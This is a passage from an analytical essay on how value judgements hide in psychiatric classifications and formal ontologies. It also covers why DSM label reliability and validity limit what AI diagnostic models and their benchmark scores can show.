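Preventing invented diagnoses seems to be a smaller benefit, at least for personality disorders, because the ungrounded models in Drożdż and colleagues' study produced only one category from outside the current frameworks. The models more often gave a real diagnosis to the wrong person, which a closed list of diagnoses would not have prevented.

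## How value judgements become invisible in formal ontologies

A written reference makes some mistakes easier to find, such as the one in the *MENTALBENCH* entry on adjustment disorder. Value judgements are harder to find because an entry can match the manual exactly without showing which harms a committee weighed against each other.

### From a debate to a code

Suppose an American psychiatrist diagnoses a recently widowed woman with a first episode of major depression, of moderate severity. The code for this is F32.1. Somebody who has only the code cannot recover:

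- the reasons for allowing the diagnosis so soon after a death
- the dissent, such as Allen Frances's warning about needless drugs
- the rejected options, such as also exempting people who had lost a job or a marriage
- the intended use of the criteria, which was to guide a trained clinician's judgement
- the edition of the criteria that the psychiatrist used

If records don't state which edition of the DSM was used, they can mislead researchers who combine diagnoses of major depression from before and after 2013. DSM-5 dropped the bereavement exclusion that year, so the same diagnosis covers more people under the newer criteria.

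People can look most of this up in journal articles and in the DSM's own text. But as Keet (2021) notes in *Bias in ontologies*, ontologies tend to be separate from the papers that could explain them, so software can load an ontology without any of the explanation.

In *Sorting Things Out*, which draws on the WHO's archives, Bowker and Star (1999) treat classifications as a kind of infrastructure. Classifications are usually invisible to the people who depend on them, who notice them mainly when they break down or somebody disputes them. The activists who disrupted the APA's meetings in the early 1970s made the diagnosis of homosexuality visible in this way. Bowker and Star argue that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they consider unavoidable and not always bad.

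A later chapter of their book, *Classification, Coding, and Coordination*, adds that computer systems hide the arguments and uncertainty behind a decision, so that "values, opinions, and rhetoric are frozen into codes". This also happens outside psychiatry. ICD-10's terms for one group of lymphomas come from a scheme designed to find common ground among several major classifications. The other classifications' terms appear only in the alphabetical index, and some have no exact equivalent in the main list. A code can also hide the doubts of the person who enters it. Bowker and Star mention Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists increasingly use the DSM's language with each other and with their accounting departments, though many don't believe in the categories.

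Formal ontologies are negotiated in a similar way. *Benchmarking Ontologies* compares the way a research community builds one to the work of a standards committee or a business negotiation. Ontologies can also change much faster than a printed manual. *OnEX*, a tool for tracking such changes, showed that the Gene Ontology more than doubled in size in five years, while its developers deleted or retired about 25 concepts a month. Labels that refer to those concepts are no longer valid. According to *Evolution of biomedical ontologies and mappings*, developers have no standard language for documenting changes, so researchers use software to work out how two versions differ. A label that refers to a deleted concept is easy to detect, but if developers keep a name and change what it covers, as the APA did with major depression in 2013, the old labels still look valid.

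### Eight types of bias

Keet, a computer scientist at the University of Cape Town, distinguishes eight types of bias in ontologies. Some are explicit, meaning developers choose them knowingly. Others may be deliberate or unintentional.

| Type | Explicit, or can it slip in unnoticed? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | Explicit | Whether the ontology allows abstract entities |
| Purpose | Explicit | Recording ventilation as a type of treatment, or just as a yes-or-no field |
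| Science | Explicit | Whether a virus is an organism |
| Granularity | Can slip in | Counting former soldiers as civilians in data on a war |
| Linguistic | Can slip in | One class for rivers, where French distinguishes those that reach the sea |
| Socio-cultural | Can slip in | How many spouses an employee may have |
| Political or religious | Can slip in | "Terrorist organisation" or "aggrieved group" |
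| Economic | Explicit | Classifying obesity as a disease so that treatment gets funding |

Keet uses "bias" broadly enough to include choices that involve no moral or political judgement, such as using a yes-or-no field to make a database faster. So not all eight kinds of bias in the table reflect non-epistemic values. The last three are the clearest cases of biases that do.

An explicit bias can still be invisible to most users. Keet counts economic motives as explicit because people in the field know about them. She reports that an expert panel of the Obesity Society openly gave economic benefits as its main reason for calling obesity a disease. But a doctor who finds "obesity" among the diseases in an electronic health record doesn't see the panel's reasoning. Keet acknowledges that outsiders and newcomers may need to be told about biases that insiders know well.

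The types can also be hard to tell apart. Applied to the same data, DSM-5's criteria produce more diagnoses of alcohol use disorder than DSM-IV's, mainly because the APA lowered the number of criteria required and added new ones. Critics blamed both socio-cultural factors and scientific disagreement, so this change could belong to two of the types.

Keet then looked for the eight types in three COVID-19 ontologies that different groups had built at about the same time. All three had socio-cultural and political or religious biases, and none had an economic one. In one, a spouse was the only family member who could be infected, and in another, male was the only biological sex. The developers may have left out the other options on purpose, by mistake or because they ran out of time. Keet points out that readers of the ontology can't tell which unless the developers left a note. The assessment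 is preliminary, and other assessors might have counted differently.

### Adding a robot

An ontology's axioms can also have consequences its developers did not intend. Keet gives an example from Genet, an ontology Keet helped build. It represents ethical theories such as utilitarianism and divine command theory, so that a robot could act according to its owner's moral views. Its first version lists four kinds of thing that can have moral standing (humans, non-human animals, nature and other sentient beings), and one axiom rules out any others.

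Suppose a user thinks robots have moral standing too, and has the permission and the skills to edit the ontology. The user has three options:

1. Add robots as a kind of thing with moral standing, and state that they are not humans, animals or part of nature. Everything with moral standing must belong to one of the four classes, and the user has ruled out three of them. The software therefore deduces that robots are sentient, even if the user believes that they feel nothing.
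2. Also state that robots are not sentient. There is then no class left for a robot to belong to, so the software deduces that the class of robots cannot have any members.
3. Change the original axioms, for example by removing the one that makes the list complete. This solves the problem, but the edited ontology is no longer compatible with Genet.

A list that its developers treated as complete implies both that robots are sentient and that robots with moral standing are impossible, although nobody decided either of these things.

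The same thing could happen with a diagnosis. An ontology might include an axiom that every patient with low mood after a stressful event has either major depressive disorder or an adjustment disorder. The man who has had four symptoms since he lost his job does not meet the criteria for major depression, so the software deduces that he has an adjustment disorder. If his psychiatrist records that he has neither, the record contradicts the ontology. The developer who wrote the axiom has in effect decided that nobody in this man's position is merely unhappy, even though the axiom doesn't mention normality.

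Strict logic can help expose an assumption like this. Keet expects most such conflicts to come up during development, because developers usually run reasoning software to look for errors. But if they use a simpler language that cannot express that two classes exclude each other, the software finds no contradiction and the disagreement stays hidden. A loose hierarchy such as the DSM's has the same weakness.

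Keet expects more trouble when people use ontologies to retrieve data. One of the COVID-19 ontologies classified experimental drugs in clinical trials as COVID-19 drugs, and included the claim that COVID-19 drugs treat the disease. In early 2021, a search of that ontology for COVID-19 drugs would have returned hydroxychloroquine, which was still in trials and which no country had approved for treating COVID-19.

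### Ontological flattening

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, uses the term "ontological flattening" for turning a contested meaning into a fixed technical category that people treat as neutral and find hard to challenge. "Ontology" is broader here than in computer science, and covers any practical assumption in an AI system about what exists, what can be measured and what counts as evidence. Flattening requires four conditions:

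1. The original concept is contested, or depends on its context or history.
2. An AI system fixes it as a restricted category, a proxy, a metric, a benchmark target or a rule for combining judgements.
3. The system erases disagreement, uncertainty or context, treats it as noise, or keeps it from the people who interpret the output.
4. The people affected have no meaningful way to contest or revise the category, before or after its use.

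Mushkani distinguishes flattening from several related problems and from legitimate abstraction, which any AI system needs. The examples here apply the distinctions to depression:

| | Example |
|---|---|
| Bias | Judged by the correct labels, a system misses more depressed men than depressed women |
| Measurement error | A questionnaire mistakes tiredness from a physical illness for depression |
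| Flattening | A system applies one side's line between grief and depression accurately, but treats it as settled and lets nobody challenge it |
| Legitimate abstraction | A system applies the same line within a limited scope, with its rationale and the dissent on record and a way to appeal |

Better accuracy would therefore reduce bias and measurement error but not flattening. A system could score 100% on a test and still flatten the concept the test is about.

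Suppose a hospital uses a program that applies the DSM-5 criteria to the widow's record and outputs her code, F32.1.

The first condition holds, since psychiatrists disagreed about whether bereavement should rule out the diagnosis. People also disagree about what a mental disorder is. *Clinician and patient perspectives on the ontology of mental disorder* identified six understandings of it from interviews with clinicians and patients. These include a disease, an existential problem and a deviation from social norms. The second condition holds too, because the program can output only codes.

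The third depends on what the program shows besides the code. It hides the disagreement if it outputs the code alone, but not if it adds that she is recently bereaved and that ICD-11 sets a higher threshold for people in her situation. The fourth depends on the hospital. The widow could probably ask for a second opinion on whether she has five symptoms, but that would challenge only the program's output. To satisfy Mushkani, she or people like her would also need some say over the bereavement rule.

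The code does not qualify by itself, because a psychiatrist can write F32.1 on a form and explain their doubts in the notes. The code qualifies when a program outputs nothing else, in a hospital where patients cannot question the rule.

This test makes flattening rather easy to avoid. All four conditions must hold for a classification to count as flattening, so a developer could avoid it by adding a sentence about the dispute, even if patients still had no say. Mushkani wouldn't call the result legitimate abstraction, which requires a right of revision or appeal, so it would fall between the two. The paper is not quite consistent, because another passage suggests that any one of several faults is enough to turn abstraction into flattening.

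Mushkani's evidence comes only from cities, drawing on 11 expert interviews and three of Mushkani's own projects on streets and public spaces. In one project, people compared pairs of images of public spaces on criteria such as safety and comfort. They often gave neutral answers, but the training method used majority votes to turn their judgements into a preference for one image over the other. In another, 12 people labeled 100 street scenes and disagreed on some questions more than chance would predict, so there was no stable right answer for a model to match. Mushkani chose the cases because they suited the theme and acknowledges that healthcare may work differently. One likely difference is that psychiatry has a published manual that critics can challenge, whereas people in a street photograph may not know that anyone has labeled it.

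### Inattention and imposition

Alexandrova describes two dangers of mixed claims, which are empirical claims that have a value judgement in the definition of one of their terms. Inattention is failing to notice the value judgement. For example, a British Treasury economist told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means", as if there were no other way to evaluate a policy. Imposition is when researchers build into their science a view that the people they study have good reasons to reject. If economists measure a nation's well-being only by its balance of positive and negative emotions, citizens who also care about kindness, trust or justice can reasonably object.

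Inattention to value judgements and the imposition of them can occur separately. The DSM-5 committee knew that its decision on bereavement was controversial, but a widow who regards her grief as healthy might still feel that the committee had imposed a view on her. A researcher who has never wondered why severe pain is bad is inattentive but does not impose a view on anyone.

Alexandrova warns that uncovering a value judgement hidden by a scientific formalism can take a lot of work. A fluent AI answer might hide the judgement further, though this is an inference from how such systems work, not an experimental finding.

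A clinician with the DSM open can see the list of symptoms, the threshold and the warning against using the criteria like a cookbook. A patient who reads a well-written paragraph explaining that she has major depression may see none of these. A model can easily drop the words "meets criteria for" when it puts a diagnosis into plain English.

The way developers talk about grounding may also encourage inattention. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of research on social bias in knowledge graphs, report that developers treat these graphs as a source of truth and add them to language models to make the models more factual. But people often write the underlying ontologies by hand, and their opinions and personal choices shape them. Even a purely factual graph can mislead. A system that generalized from an accurate list of American presidents, all of them men, would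 predict that a woman cannot become president. Researchers who look for bias can also miss assumptions about categories. *Ontologies in Design* (2025), which examines such assumptions at several stages of language-model development, found that earlier work had focused overwhelmingly on the values behind decisions such as what training data to include.

AI could make the imposition of value judgements worse because one system may answer millions of people. Two psychiatrists who disagree about grief will treat their patients differently, and a patient who dislikes one of them can try the other. If both rely on the same system, the patient may get the same answer twice and mistake it for independent agreement.

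On the other hand, a patient can ask a chatbot whether psychiatrists agree about grief and depression, and a good one will describe the dispute, which a printed code cannot do. Researchers could test which effect is larger by presenting one diagnosis as a bare code, a fluent paragraph, or a paragraph that mentions the dispute, and asking readers how far they think experts agree.

### The realist reply

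Ontological realists would object that this treats an ontology as a record of opinions. According to *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology*, which criticizes realism as a method, realists and their opponents, the conceptualists, agree that the world exists independently of anybody's mind. Realists believe that categories do too, while conceptualists believe that categories are products of social agreement.

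Werner Ceusters and the philosopher Barry Smith, two leading realists, apply the view to psychiatry in *Foundations for a realist ontology of mental disease* (Ceusters and Smith, 2010). They argue that an ontology's quality depends mainly on how accurately it represents the structure of reality. A term can fail to refer to anything even though people believe it does, and developers should correct the ontology once scientists discover this. "Drapetomania" would be such a term, since no disease made enslaved people run away.

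Ceusters and Smith regard many existing definitions as more or less arbitrary decisions about words. ICD-10, for example, defines severe mental retardation partly by an IQ below about 35, but there is no medical reason to think that two otherwise similar patients with IQs of 33 and 35 have different diseases. Ceusters and Smith also separate the disease in the patient from the clinician's beliefs about it and from the diagnosis in the record. This separation is an advantage over a system that stores only codes. It also fits Kendler's indexical view, because it allows for a diagnosis that is correct by the manual but wrong about the patient.

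But the realists still need to define what makes something a disorder. For Ceusters and Smith, a disorder is a physical part or combination of parts of the body that is "clinically abnormal", which means that:

1. it is not part of the life plan for an organism of that type (this excludes pregnancy and ageing)
2. it is causally linked to a higher risk of pain, suffering, other feelings of illness, dysfunction or death
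3. the higher risk exceeds a certain threshold

Ceusters and Smith define a mental disorder as a disorder in the parts of the body involved in mental functioning. They do not give the threshold for a disorder, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing between four symptoms and five. Their account of mental health raises another problem. They write that in a mentally healthy person, perceptions and emotions match reality and behavior is "appropriate to its context". People could disagree about whether Simon, the lawyer who found messages from God in candle wax, meets either condition.

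Homosexuality is a harder test of the definition. Socarides, who believed that evolution had programmed people to mate with the opposite sex, could have argued that it was outside the human life plan. If discrimination makes gay people suffer, their orientation is also causally linked to suffering, and the definition does not exclude suffering that other people cause. Ceusters and Smith could reply that nobody has found a bodily disorder in gay people. But they assume that all mental symptoms have a physical basis, and presumably all desires do too, so finding one would not show that anything was wrong. That would depend on what counts as "clinically abnormal". Ceusters and Smith test their framework using Pies's account of how diseases are discovered. Pies does exclude suffering that is simply a consequence of society's punitive responses. Ceusters and Smith could add a similar clause, but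 they would still need to say what belongs in the life plan.

Other ontology builders have noticed the difficulty. *Scalable representations of diseases in biomedical ontologies* adapts the same definitions and keeps the threshold, but leaves out the life plan, which it calls "highly controversial", and sets aside the boundary between normal and abnormal. Without the life plan, the definition seems to count pregnancy as pathological, since pregnancy raises the risk of pain and death.

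Ceusters and Smith admit that cultures differ over which mental conditions are clinically significant, but argue that schizophrenia is the same condition everywhere, just as influenza is the same infection whatever people call it. That may be true. As Claire Pouncey argues in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, whether disorders exist and how anyone could know about them are separate issues. But a condition can be the same everywhere without everyone having to call it a disorder. Ceusters and Smith also accept that several classifications of the same reality can be equally valid, and that what a classification should include depends on its purpose. Their view is therefore closer to Ludwig's than their criticism of the DSM might suggest.

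Realists are right that some disputes are about errors. If researchers found that major depression was really two diseases with different causes, an ontology that treated it as one would be wrong regardless of any vote. Their method also works well where people agree about what is bad. *Development of the International Classification of Diseases Ontology (ICDO)* lists several major ontologies that share the realist definition of disease, and *Representing Dental Caries and Dysbiosis within the Oral Microbiome* (2025) applies that definition to tooth decay, which hardly anyone would defend as part of a healthy life. But even if neuroscientists could describe exactly what was happening in the grieving widow's brain three weeks after the death, the developers would still have to decide how much suffering, and for how long, belongs in the human life plan.

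## How an invalid category affects data, models and test scores

The validity of a diagnostic category matters for AI because developers use diagnoses both to train models and to check their answers.

### Three faults in a label

Developers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth. Such labels can have three different faults:

- **Random error.** A tired clinician overlooks a symptom, or a patient forgets to mention one. These mistakes can affect any patient and go in either direction.
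- **Systematic bias.** Clinicians keep making the same mistake about the same kind of patient. van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, gives the example of autism, which clinicians often fail to diagnose in women.
- **An invalid category.** Clinicians apply the criteria correctly, but the people who meet them have too little in common to support the conclusions that others draw from the diagnosis, such as which treatment to try.

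A common remedy for uncertain labels is to ask several clinicians and take the majority view. This works well against random error. If each of five clinicians independently has an 80% chance of diagnosing a patient correctly, the majority will be right about 94% of the time.

Using the majority view of a panel can make errors caused by bias more common. Suppose each clinician has only a 40% chance of recognizing autism in a particular woman. A single clinician will miss it 60% of the time, but the majority of a panel of five will miss it about 68% of the time. If the category is invalid, a larger panel makes the labels more consistent, but the category still doesn't support the conclusions people draw from it.

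### How often two clinicians agree

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how reliably clinicians at 11 academic centers could make DSM-5 diagnoses in tests run before the manual was published. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions in their usual way, then each completed a computerized checklist of the criteria. Neither knew of any earlier diagnosis.

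The researchers measured agreement with kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that two clinicians would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them. If they chose at random, both would diagnose about 9 patients and neither would diagnose about 49, so they would agree on about 58. Kappa is 0 if they agree on only 58 patients and 1 if they agree on all 100.

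The trials produced usable results for 23 diagnoses, including these:

| Diagnosis | Kappa | The researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | Very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder (in children) | 0.69 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | Good |
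| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 0.00 | Unacceptable |

The ratings are generous. Some psychiatrists had already objected that researchers elsewhere in medicine described a kappa of about 0.4 as poor.

With a kappa of 0.28, the two clinicians in the example would agree on about 70 of the 100 patients. They would both diagnose depression in only about 15, so the second clinician would confirm about half of the first's depression diagnoses. With PTSD's kappa of 0.67, the second would confirm about 77%. A model that copied the first clinician's depression diagnoses perfectly would score about 70% when tested against the second clinician's diagnoses, and so would a program that never diagnosed depression.

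*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal, calls the result for major depression "obviously a problem". The criteria for depression were the same as in DSM-IV, so the revision cannot have caused the problem. The researchers suspect that overlapping disorders explain much of it. One clinician may find that a patient meets the full criteria for depression, generalized anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. They then agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three diagnoses, even if they heard the same symptoms. Earlier trials often excluded such patients.

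Reliability also depends on where and how clinicians make the diagnosis. In the field trials, the kappa for adult depression was 0.42 at the University of California, Los Angeles, but 0.13 in San Antonio. A fixed script seems to help a great deal. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people took the same structured interview twice, and the kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalized anxiety. The comparison is rough because that study covered disorders at any time in a person's life, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in the field trials came from how clinicians gathered and interpreted information, which developers could partly fix.

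Van Oosterzee describes the reliability of DSM diagnoses as generally acceptable. That is fair for PTSD and autism, but not for major depression as clinicians usually diagnose it.

The field-trial researchers acknowledge that better reliability would not make a category valid, but add that a diagnosis cannot be valid without being reliable. This is true of one clinician's diagnoses, though averaging several unreliable diagnoses can produce a better one if the errors are random.

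### What people with the same diagnosis share

The rule for major depression (at least five of nine symptoms, one of them a core symptom) allows 227 combinations. The number of ways to choose *k* symptoms from nine is 9! / (*k*! (9 − *k*)!). Combinations without a core symptom use only the other seven symptoms, so they have to be subtracted:

| Symptoms present | All combinations | Without a core symptom | Combinations that qualify |
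|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 21 | 105 |
| 6 | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| 7 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 256 | 29 | 227 |

The list has only nine symptoms, so two patients with five each must share at least one, but they may share only one. Of the 5,460 possible pairs of different qualifying five-symptom combinations, 210 have just one symptom in common.

Three of the nine items cover opposites, such as sleeping too little or too much. Counting the opposites separately raises the number of combinations from 227 to 945.

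These figures are totals of possible symptom combinations, some of which may be very rare in patients. Varied symptoms don't make a category invalid, either. People with influenza also have different symptoms, but they share a virus, and a doctor who knows this can predict a good deal about them. It matters more whether people with major depression share a cause, a course or a response to treatment.

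A DSM diagnosis can be a poor guide to who will benefit from a treatment. According to the editorial on the field trials, the severity of a patient's symptoms helps identify who will respond specifically to medication, and anxiety alongside depression makes antidepressants much less effective. The DSM-IV criteria captured neither difference. DSM-5 kept the criteria but let clinicians add a note that a patient is also anxious. Van Oosterzee cites evidence that recovery rates in cognitive behavioral therapy are very similar across DSM diagnoses. Some distinctions between diagnoses are more useful. For example, psychiatrists usually prescribe different drugs for bipolar disorder and major depression.

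### Overlap between diagnoses

At the Houston field-trial site, the average patient qualified for about 1.5 of the six groups that the researchers were recruiting. Only a minority of patients with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalized anxiety had just one of those four disorders. If the categories separated distinct illnesses, most patients should fit only one.

Other patients fit no specific category. Van Oosterzee reports that 40–90% of eating disorder diagnoses were "not otherwise specified", a label for people who didn't meet the strict criteria for anorexia or bulimia. Those figures predate DSM-5.

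Geneticists have looked for boundaries that symptoms might hide. *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025) analyzed data on more than a million cases. It found that common genetic variants tend to raise the risk of several disorders together, in five groups:

- compulsive disorders, such as anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)
- schizophrenia and bipolar disorder
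- neurodevelopmental disorders, such as autism and ADHD
- "internalizing" disorders (major depression, PTSD and anxiety)
- substance use disorders

On average, these five factors explained about 66% of the genetic variance in each disorder, with exceptions such as Tourette's syndrome, where they left 87% unexplained. A later study, *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders*, found that the five-factor model still fitted newer data on 13 disorders well.

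*Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* (Keser, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calculated the genetic correlations between 11 disorders. A genetic correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the variants that raise the risk of one disorder also raise the risk of another. The average was 0.29, but the correlation was 0.90 between anxiety and major depression and −0.11 between OCD and ADHD. On this evidence, the distinction between depression and anxiety is much harder to defend than the one between OCD and ADHD.

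Keser and colleagues then statistically removed the genetic risk that all 11 disorders share. Seven of the disorders still had significant variants of their own, including 118 for schizophrenia and 14 for major depression. The exact numbers depend on a model with a single shared factor, and that model did not fit the data especially well. Still, the results are evidence against the view that the categories are arbitrary.

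Single diagnoses can also be divided. *Genomic dimensions deconstruct the clinical heterogeneity of bipolar disorder* found four genetic factors within bipolar disorder, though the factors were closely correlated. Brain scans also provide evidence that different disorders overlap. Dockrill (2026), in *Five Different Psychiatric Disorders Share One Hidden Brain Glitch, Scans Reveal*, reports a study of more than 3,000 people that found a pattern common to five disorders.

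The genetic studies are limited because they rely mainly on people of European ancestry and start from the existing diagnoses. If doctors diagnose depression in some people who have an anxiety disorder, the two disorders will look more alike genetically than they are. The results also depend on which patients researchers recruit. *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* gives the genetic correlation between depression and schizophrenia as 0.45 in people of East Asian ancestry and 0.22 in people of European ancestry. The difference comes from one group of patients with severe, recurrent depression, so the same label covered different kinds of patient.

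Whether overlap makes a diagnosis invalid depends on what people use it for. The overlap between anxiety and depression is a serious problem for a geneticist looking for the causes of depression alone. A therapist may still have good reason to distinguish the two conditions, because helping someone with panic attacks involves different exercises from helping someone who can't get out of bed.

### Van Oosterzee's argument

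Van Oosterzee argues that AI trained on DSM diagnoses will not really benefit patients. The argument concerns supervised models, which learn from cases that experts have already labeled:

1. Developers train a supervised model to reproduce experts' labels, which makes it an "expert mimicry" system.
2. In psychiatry, the experts usually take their labels from the DSM.
3. Many DSM diagnoses have low validity, because they describe symptoms but reveal little about a patient's prognosis or the best treatment.
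4. Developers can clean random errors and some biases out of the data, but they can't clean out low validity.
5. So when a model's output is a DSM diagnosis, it can never be more valid or predictive than the clinician's own diagnosis.

Van Oosterzee also argues that a model's accuracy does not validate the category. In one of the paper's examples, a model distinguished brain scans of people with major depression from scans of healthy people with 79–83% accuracy. That accuracy measures only how often the model agreed with the psychiatrists' diagnoses, so it does not show that the model found the biological basis of depression. To check whether it had, researchers would need a second set of labels based on the underlying mechanism, and nobody knows what that mechanism is.

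The paper accepts that a model could still give a useful second opinion, make diagnoses more reliable, or help where no trained clinician is available. These exceptions are fairly large, given how low the kappa for depression was and how many places have few psychiatrists.

### Can a model be better than its labels?

The fifth step is too strong when the errors in the labels are random. Suppose half of a large group of patients have a real condition and clinicians label 80% of the group correctly. If the mistakes are unrelated to anything in the patients' data, the model cannot learn to predict them. It can still learn what the correctly labeled patients have in common, and with enough cases it may become more accurate than the clinicians.

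Let model A learn the condition in this way and be right about 95% of patients. Let model B imitate the clinicians by picking up hints of their opinions in the notes, so that it matches 90% of their labels. If each model's own errors are random too, the results are:

| | Right about the patient | Matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 80% | 100% |
| Model A | 95% | 77% |
| Model B | 74% | 90% |

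Model A matches a label when both are right (0.95 × 0.80) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.20), so it matches 77% of the labels. A developer who compared the models by their test scores would choose model B, although model B is worse than the clinicians.

Van Oosterzee similarly argues that a model which found the correct pattern would get a low score because some of the labels are wrong. A model could therefore be more valid than the clinicians without its score showing it. This supports the claim about accuracy but undermines the claim that a model can never do better than its labels.

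Van Oosterzee also says that we would never know whether such a model had found a pattern that validates the diagnosis. This seems too pessimistic, because researchers can test a diagnosis without knowing the mechanism behind it. They could follow patients for whom the model's output differs from the clinicians' diagnosis. If the model's output is bipolar disorder for people whom clinicians diagnosed with major depression, and many of them later have a manic episode, the model was probably right.

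Bias is harder to overcome because it forms a pattern that the model can learn. If clinicians regularly miss autism in women, a model trained on their diagnoses will tend to miss it too, and tests that use similar diagnoses will score those misses as correct.

### An accurate diagnosis that predicts little

When a category is invalid, even perfect labels do not help much. Suppose a clinic has 2,000 patients, half of whom meet the criteria for a diagnosis, D. A treatment works for 40% of the patients with D and 30% of the rest.

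A developer builds a model that is 95% sensitive (it detects 95% of the patients with D) and 95% specific (it correctly clears 95% of the patients without D). The model sorts the patients as follows:

| Model's answer | Patients with D | Patients without D | Patients who respond | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 950 | 50 | 380 + 15 = 395 | 39.5% |
| Not D | 50 | 950 | 20 + 285 = 305 | 30.5% |

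A perfect model would separate the groups only slightly more, 40% against 30%. If the clinic can treat 1,000 patients, choosing them at random would help about 350. Choosing them with a model that was 80% sensitive and specific would help 380, the 95% model would help 395 and a perfect one would help 400. The large improvement in test scores from 80% to 95% would therefore help only 15 more people in every 1,000 treated.

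The calculation assumes that once we know whether a patient has D, the model's output adds no information about whether the treatment will work. But it might, for example if the model tends to be more confident about severe cases and severe cases respond better. Its confidence could then predict response better than a perfect diagnosis would, but the developer would discover this only by recording which patients responded.

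Developers could also train a model to predict response to treatment directly. Suppose the treatment works for half of the clinic's severe cases and a fifth of its mild ones, and that half the patients with D and half of those without it are severe cases. A model that detected only severity would sort patients into groups with response rates of 50% and 20%, a gap three times as large as perfect knowledge of D would give, but it would diagnose D no better than chance.

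Van Oosterzee recommends this change of target, from diagnosis to prognosis, choice of treatment and prevention. A model's score would then measure its usefulness to patients more directly, but the change would not remove value judgements. Someone would still have to decide how much improvement counts as a response to treatment, and whether a patient who is less sad but emotionally numb has improved.

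Published scores usually measure only how often a model gives the same diagnosis as doctors. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (2026) tested three older language models on the admission notes of 9,923 psychiatric inpatients in China. The best, GPT-4.0, gave the exact ICD-10 diagnosis that the hospital's doctors had reached by discharge for 71.7% of patients. The test was demanding because the model saw only the admission notes, but the researchers had excluded 2,896 other patients with incomplete records or unclear diagnoses. The psychiatrists who graded the answers generally agreed on whether an answer matched the discharge diagnosis (kappa = 0.82), but this does not show that other psychiatrists would have made the same diagnosis.

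### From medical records to the next model

An error in a diagnosis can spread beyond the patient's own treatment. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clinicians disagree about diagnoses | Measured in field trials |
| Models learn to match clinicians' diagnoses | Measured in many tests |
| Doubts in a patient's notes influence later clinicians | Some research |
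| Models trained on those notes repeat the doubts | Conjecture |
| Models' diagnoses enter records and train later models | Conjecture |
| Benchmarks reward the errors and steer development | Surveys of benchmarks, and argument |
| A diagnosis changes how people see themselves | Research on stigma |
| Those changes alter the category | Mostly historical argument |

*Scaling injustice* (Akinlade, 2026) traces how doubts about dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and recurrent gaps in memory, affect patients' records. Many clinicians doubt the diagnosis, and patients typically wait 6 to 12 years for it, collecting other diagnoses and skeptical notes in the meantime. For example, writing that a patient "claims to have no memory" of an event, rather than "reports amnesia", suggests that the patient is lying. The next clinician reads the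 note and starts with the same doubts. Electronic records make this worse because their fixed fields can't properly represent someone with several identities.

Akinlade warns that AI systems trained on such records will learn the skepticism and repeat it on a much larger scale. This is plausible, since language models learn from wording as well as from codes. But the article doesn't test any models, and the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by giving a model two versions of the same record, one skeptical and one neutral, and comparing its diagnoses.

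The example also shows why a developer can't fix the records just by cleaning them. Akinlade regards the doubts as unjust and mistaken. A psychiatrist who thinks some patients develop these symptoms through suggestion would say the doubts are sometimes correct. Rewriting every skeptical note in neutral language would remove what Akinlade sees as prejudice but the psychiatrist sees as clinical information.

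Retraining could feed the error back into the model. This would happen if a clinician accepted a model's diagnosis and a developer later treated the record as an independent expert label. Akinlade expects AI to scale up clinicians' failures "exponentially", but a simple calculation suggests that this depends on how often clinicians defer to the model.

Suppose that clinicians working alone would diagnose a disorder in 20% of patients, and that each new model diagnoses it 2 percentage points more often than its training records do. If a share *a* of the recorded diagnoses comes from the model and the rest come from clinicians' own judgement, the recorded rate eventually settles at:

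20% + 2% × *a* / (1 − *a*)

The rate settles at 22% when half the diagnoses come from the model, and at 38% when nine in ten do. It would keep rising only if clinicians accepted every suggestion, and then by a constant 2 points a round. Independent judgement therefore limits the increase, as long as clinicians' own standards don't drift towards the model's. But the loop doesn't correct any error already in the clinicians' own 20% rate.

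Developers could avoid most of this by recording whether each diagnosis came from a clinician or a model, and whether the clinician saw the model's answer first.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method of scoring. Its construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. They found that:

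- 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested
- 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks

About 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none, based on the first of these figures. The review covered language-model benchmarks in general, so psychiatric ones could be better or worse. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. When two of them assessed the same article, their average kappa was 0.52, a level of agreement the DSM-5 researchers would have called good.

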